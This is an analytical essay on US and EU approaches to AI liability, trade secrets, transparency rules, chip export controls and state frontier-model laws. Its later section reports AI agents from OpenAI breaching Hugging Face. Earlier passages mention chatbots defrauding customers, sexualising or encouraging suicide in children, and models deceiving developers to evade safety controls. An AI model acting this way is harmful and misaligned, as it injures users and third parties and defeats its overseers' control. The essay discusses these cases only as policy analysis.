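Sharkey is the more optimistic of the two scholars about products liability, though she does not think it should work alone. Her model is the regulation of medicines. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before it goes on sale. Lawsuits afterwards expose dangers that the trials missed, and the agency can use this information to impose new requirements. With AI, regulators know too little at first to write good rules, so she would use liability during the transition to make companies test their products and disclose what they find.

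Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and because it covers harms that involve no commercial sale. For example, a company might injure people with a model that it uses only internally, or fail to stop thieves from copying a model. Products liability would be hard to apply in either case.

But Ramakrishnan thinks courts need to change negligence law in two ways for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. One concerns economic and emotional harm. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone, because negligence law protects people from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The same is true of a child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot engages her in sexual conversation.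 Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care that their models don't do anything that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

The other change would make cases easier to prove. When a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, he thinks the family should be able to get their case to a jury based on what the chatbot did, without first finding evidence of carelessness inside the company. They might well find that evidence eventually, but the cost of searching for it lowers the settlement they can expect and may stop them from suing.

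These changes are fairly large, which makes it harder to accept Villasenor's claim that products liability will adapt as it did to earlier technologies. He may still be right, because courts have made changes of this size before. Sharkey's history includes the ruling that first let injured motorists sue a carmaker with whom they had no contract. But until courts make these changes, the defrauded customer and the distressed child are examples of the gaps that lawmakers should look for under Villasenor's 2025 rule.

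Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree most sharply about whether lawsuits will bring out information about AI's risks. Sharkey expects that they will, while Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since their findings could later help a plaintiff. Sharkey could answer that failing to test a product may itself be a breach of duty. But her main example is the drug industry, where federal law already forces companies to run trials, submit the results and update their warnings. Lawsuits probably produce more information there because companies can't choose to remain ignorant. Without similar duties for AI developers, Ramakrishnan's prediction seems more likely.

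He concludes that government or neutral outside experts urgently need the power to check, before harm occurs, whether developers are investigating and reducing the risks of their models. Villasenor's rule may allow this. If Villasenor accepts that existing law fails to address a harm when it discourages companies from looking for it, a duty to investigate would fill a gap in the law.

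## What does he object to in new AI rules in the United States and Europe?

Villasenor objects mainly to rules that would make AI companies hand over valuable secrets and to rules meant to slow AI down. He set out both objections to the House subcommittee in May 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington with a cheap and capable model. The chairman, Darrell Issa, was receptive. According to the House Judiciary Committee's record, Issa opened the hearing by warning that Congress could not require companies to disclose trade secrets "under the guise of transparency".

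### Databases that would attract hackers

Villasenor's example of a dangerous reporting rule comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The rule would have required some companies to tell the government how they protected their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. They would also have had to report the location and power of their large computing clusters. Villasenor argued that hackers working for foreign governments would immediately target a database of this information and would probably get in, and that they could then use what they learned to break into the companies. As a precedent, he cited a hack of government computers that exposed the records of 21.5 million people.

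This is a good argument against collecting details of companies' defences, since a list covering every leading company would greatly help a thief. It is much weaker against other kinds of report. If a company told the government that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, a hacker who read the report would be no closer to stealing the model.

The companies' own security has also failed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified alongside Villasenor and returned to Congress a year later. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google employee who took confidential files on the company's chips, and hackers who stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data.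 Villasenor's objection is still valid, because a government database would give thieves another target, but the extra risk depends on what the database contains and how well the government guards it.

### Trade secrets and transparency

Villasenor also argued that broad transparency requirements would force American companies to reveal what sets them apart from competitors. He worries most about rules that require details of a system's inner workings before any sign that the system is faulty.

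A company's AI trade secrets can include its algorithms, source code, the way it chooses training data, and what it has learned from testing about improving performance. Villasenor told the subcommittee that even companies with "open" models keep much of this secret. They may publish the weights but not the training data or the code. Patents can't replace trade secret protection, he said, because nobody can patent a million lines of source code.

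Villasenor would extend trade secret protection to algorithms that nobody at the company that owns them understands. Suppose an AI system adapts until its algorithm is very different from the one the engineers wrote, and it works extremely well but they no longer know how. A dishonest employee has the system print a readable description, takes it without looking at it, and studies it only after founding a rival company. Villasenor thinks it would be absurd if the first company could not sue just because none of its staff had understood the algorithm. Federal law supports him, since its test is whether the information is valuable because *other* people don't know it. To win, though, the company would have to learn enough about the algorithm to describe it to the court.

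I find no flaw in this as property law, but it complicates transparency, because a company could own an algorithm it can't explain to a regulator. A rule about how well such a system performs would be easier to follow than one about how it works, and would probably require the company to reveal less.

Villasenor accepts some disclosure, but when the federal government needs a trade secret, he wants it to promise confidentiality expressly. He relies on *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court held that business information counts as confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The promise has limits. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* points out that the federal crime of leaking trade secrets covers only disclosures "not authorized by law", so another law could permit the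 release.

Villasenor also supports limited disclosure in lawsuits. An injured person may need outside experts to examine the source code, and he would let them do so under a protective order, a court order restricting who may see the information. Issa was sceptical, calling such an order a promise that people have historically not kept. Christopher Mohr, who heads a software industry association, told the subcommittee that judges can tighten an order when the risk is high, for example by logging who sees the material or making lawyers personally liable for leaks.

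Villasenor is also wary of companies that claim too much as trade secrets. An engineer who spends five years developing algorithms may not take them to a new employer, but she may take her general skill and experience, and he credits this freedom with many of the country's AI start-ups. In a 2024 article, he likewise argues against a "maximalist approach" to defining trade secrets. When Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked him at the hearing about driving away foreign researchers, he called the risks "enormous", because at least half of America's AI talent comes from overseas.

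Given these limits, his 2025 position is closer to the one in his 2020 Brookings paper than his complaint about a "steady drumbeat" of calls to regulate or his heading about "fear-based regulation" suggests.

### Toner's reply

Toner told the same hearing that the government could protect companies' secrets and still learn much more about their models. The secrets that most need protection, in her view, are the models themselves, the methods for building them, the training datasets and the chip designs. What the public and the government most need to know is different:

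- how models perform in tests for dangerous abilities
- what goals developers train them to pursue
- why developers think their safety measures are good enough
- how far AI is already automating AI research
- what employees have to say when they see something worrying

She sees little overlap between the two lists. Companies could report items on both lists to the government through secure channels, or let outside auditors work inside their offices under a confidentiality agreement. She also corrected Representative Jamie Raskin when he included training data among the things she wanted companies to disclose.

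Villasenor partly agrees with Toner. He said that many transparency duties would involve trade secrets and some would not. When Representative Hank Johnson then asked him whether disclosure rules could avoid trade secrets, he answered, "In general, it is possible", though it would probably depend on the sector. So Villasenor and Toner disagree mostly about how often disclosure rules conflict with trade secrets.

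For frontier models, Toner has the better argument, because she names the information she wants and most of it would not help a competitor build anything. Test results are the hardest case, because Villasenor counts lessons from testing as a possible trade secret and a very detailed report could reveal some of them. A score on a hacking test, though, would reveal almost nothing. His point about sectors is stronger in areas like credit scoring, where a rejected borrower wants to know how the lender calculated her score and that calculation may be what the lender is trying to protect.

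### Would European regulators protect American secrets?

Villasenor expects foreign governments to care less than the U.S. government about American companies' secrets. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a regulator elsewhere has little reason to preserve their advantage. He left the remedy for "another day". He did not assess the European Union's AI Act in his testimony, so applying his criteria to it is inference.

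The Act makes developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. They must also inform companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents.

The documentation duty fits his criteria fairly well. The developer keeps the files until a regulator asks for them, so the government doesn't need a permanent database that hackers could attack. The training summary fits less well, because it is public and the choice of data can be a trade secret. But *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a risk that companies will disclose too little under the European Commission's template for that summary.

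Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar complaint about the Act's confidentiality rules. Regulators can get protected information only when it is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, and a company can often delay them just by claiming that information is confidential. If so, Villasenor's prediction about foreign regulators is wrong here, or at least the Act's drafters cared more about secrecy than he expected.

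The EU's Court of Justice has also found a compromise that resembles the protective orders he favours. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, an Austrian customer wanted to know how an automated credit check had led a phone company to refuse a contract. The court ruled in 2025 that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. Some critics would go further and remove trade secret protection wherever the public interest is strong enough. Keller and Aplin argue in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency* that such exceptions would be uncertain, too broad and ineffective.

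### Slowing AI down

In the last part of his testimony, Villasenor argued that America would lose ground by adopting policies meant to impede AI, because its rivals would certainly not adopt them. He rejects the premise that AI is an existential threat, but he did not explain why to the subcommittee. He made his comparison with the internet of the mid-1990s in the same part of the testimony.

The comparison is persuasive against a rule meant to cause delay, but it has little bearing on a duty to publish test results, which leaves a company free to build what it likes. Someone who rejects the existential threat can also still want rules about hacking or biological weapons. In the same testimony, Villasenor himself foresaw a foreign adversary launching an AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure, and said only AI-powered defences could counter it.

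Toner told Johnson that regulation need not slow the industry. If customers distrust AI products because of fabricated output, rules that make the products more reliable could increase sales. She agreed that some rules would do harm, such as a mandatory twelve-step checklist for every developer. She also said that people who cite competition with China tend to forget its "pretty hefty regulations" on its AI industry. Both witnesses could be right about China, since a government can regulate AI heavily without wanting to impede it.

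### Chip exports

In *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025), Villasenor also argued that controls meant to slow China down may be speeding up its progress, because engineers with few chips find ways to use them more efficiently.

That August he made a longer case in Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). Nvidia had designed a chip called the H20 to stay within Biden's export limits. After DeepSeek's release, the Trump administration restricted the chip anyway, which cost Nvidia over $5 billion, and then promised in July to license sales again. Villasenor argued that a shortage of American chips would lead China to invest more in its own, especially Huawei's. Huawei also sells huge numbers of phones and other devices outside the United States. If its chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers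 who used those devices would have a reason to buy Huawei data centres too. He would therefore let American companies sell China highly capable chips, though not the best ones.

Toner disagreed at the hearing. She called the controls imperfect but potentially "a huge success", and said DeepSeek had trained its model on chips it bought before the government closed a gap in the rules. She added that DeepSeek's chief executive regards computing power as his biggest limitation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also rejects the view that the controls have backfired.

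Villasenor's argument depends on China investing less in chips if it can buy American ones. Mohr's testimony gives reason to doubt that, since China already plans to rely less on foreign technology whatever the United States sells. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* also finds that restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking capacity, which is evidence against the view that controls generally backfire. But Villasenor's August article is about finished chips, which the United States could sell while still withholding the machines that make them.

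### California, New York and Illinois

In his testimony, Villasenor does not assess any of the three main state laws on frontier models, so this too applies his criteria rather than reporting his own judgment.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The framework must cover how a company secures its unreleased model weights, which seems similar to the information Villasenor wanted to keep out of government databases. But the law protects confidentiality well, because a company may redact trade secrets and security details if it gives its reasons, and the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests. Villasenor also demands that new rules address only harms that existing law misses, and whether SB 53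 does so depends on whether a lack of information counts as such a harm.

New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 1, 2027, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and also lets them redact trade secrets. The shorter deadline gives a company less time to work out which details are sensitive. Villasenor warned about state databases as well as federal ones, so each state that collects its own reports adds to the problem he described.

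Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could see far more than a regulator who reads a published framework. Villasenor accepts that outside experts may inspect source code during a lawsuit, so he might accept auditors bound to similar secrecy. But he finds compulsory disclosure most troubling when nothing has gone wrong, and the audits take place every year regardless. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law, according to Beier and MacCarthy, so two of the companies with the most to lose seem to find it acceptable. Smaller developers might find audits harder to afford.

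### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and its reporting duty is narrow. It covers stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents could break into another company without triggering the duty to report.

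The EU's requirement to report serious incidents might not help either if the agents were part of an internal test, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Ordinary breach notification laws mostly apply to the company that loses personal data, so they would require Hugging Face to report the incident, not the agents' developer.

A duty to report such break-ins would fit Villasenor's criteria better than most transparency rules. The developer would report only after a break-in, and it could describe what the agents did without revealing how it had trained them. Details of the security holes the agents used would have to stay confidential until someone fixed them. The rule would also fill a gap in existing law, which is his condition for new regulation.

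### A federal law?

Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to require a government licence for every frontier model. Independent auditors would check each model against standards from a neutral technical body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and serious violations could bring criminal penalties. At least at first, the system would cover only the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. They also criticise the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order for using thresholds based on computing power instead of actual risk.

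Licensing comes closer than any of the state laws to the regime Villasenor rejected, in which AI advances only as fast as policymakers allow. Beier and MacCarthy partly address this by proposing that a submitted audit count as approved after a fixed time, as in merger reviews. They also argue that companies would not have a free market without licensing. The administration has already used export controls as a "kill switch" on Anthropic's models, and Beier and MacCarthy think companies would be better off with a public law that limits this power. Villasenor testified a year before that episode, so his testimony does not address this argument.

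The preemption debate has narrowed since the Senate rejected the broad ban on state AI laws in 2025. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would require outside audits, and it separates developers from deployers partly to reduce conflicts over preemption. Beier and MacCarthy think companies could exploit this distinction to evade the rules, since some, such as OpenAI, are both. They would have Congress override the states only on existential risks from biological weapons and cybersecurity, and leave consumer protection, privacy and tort law alone for now. Their proposal might override parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it would preserve the products liability law that Villasenor relies on. Companies might also file one set of confidential reports instead of one in each state, although a single federal database would be a more attractive target for hackers.
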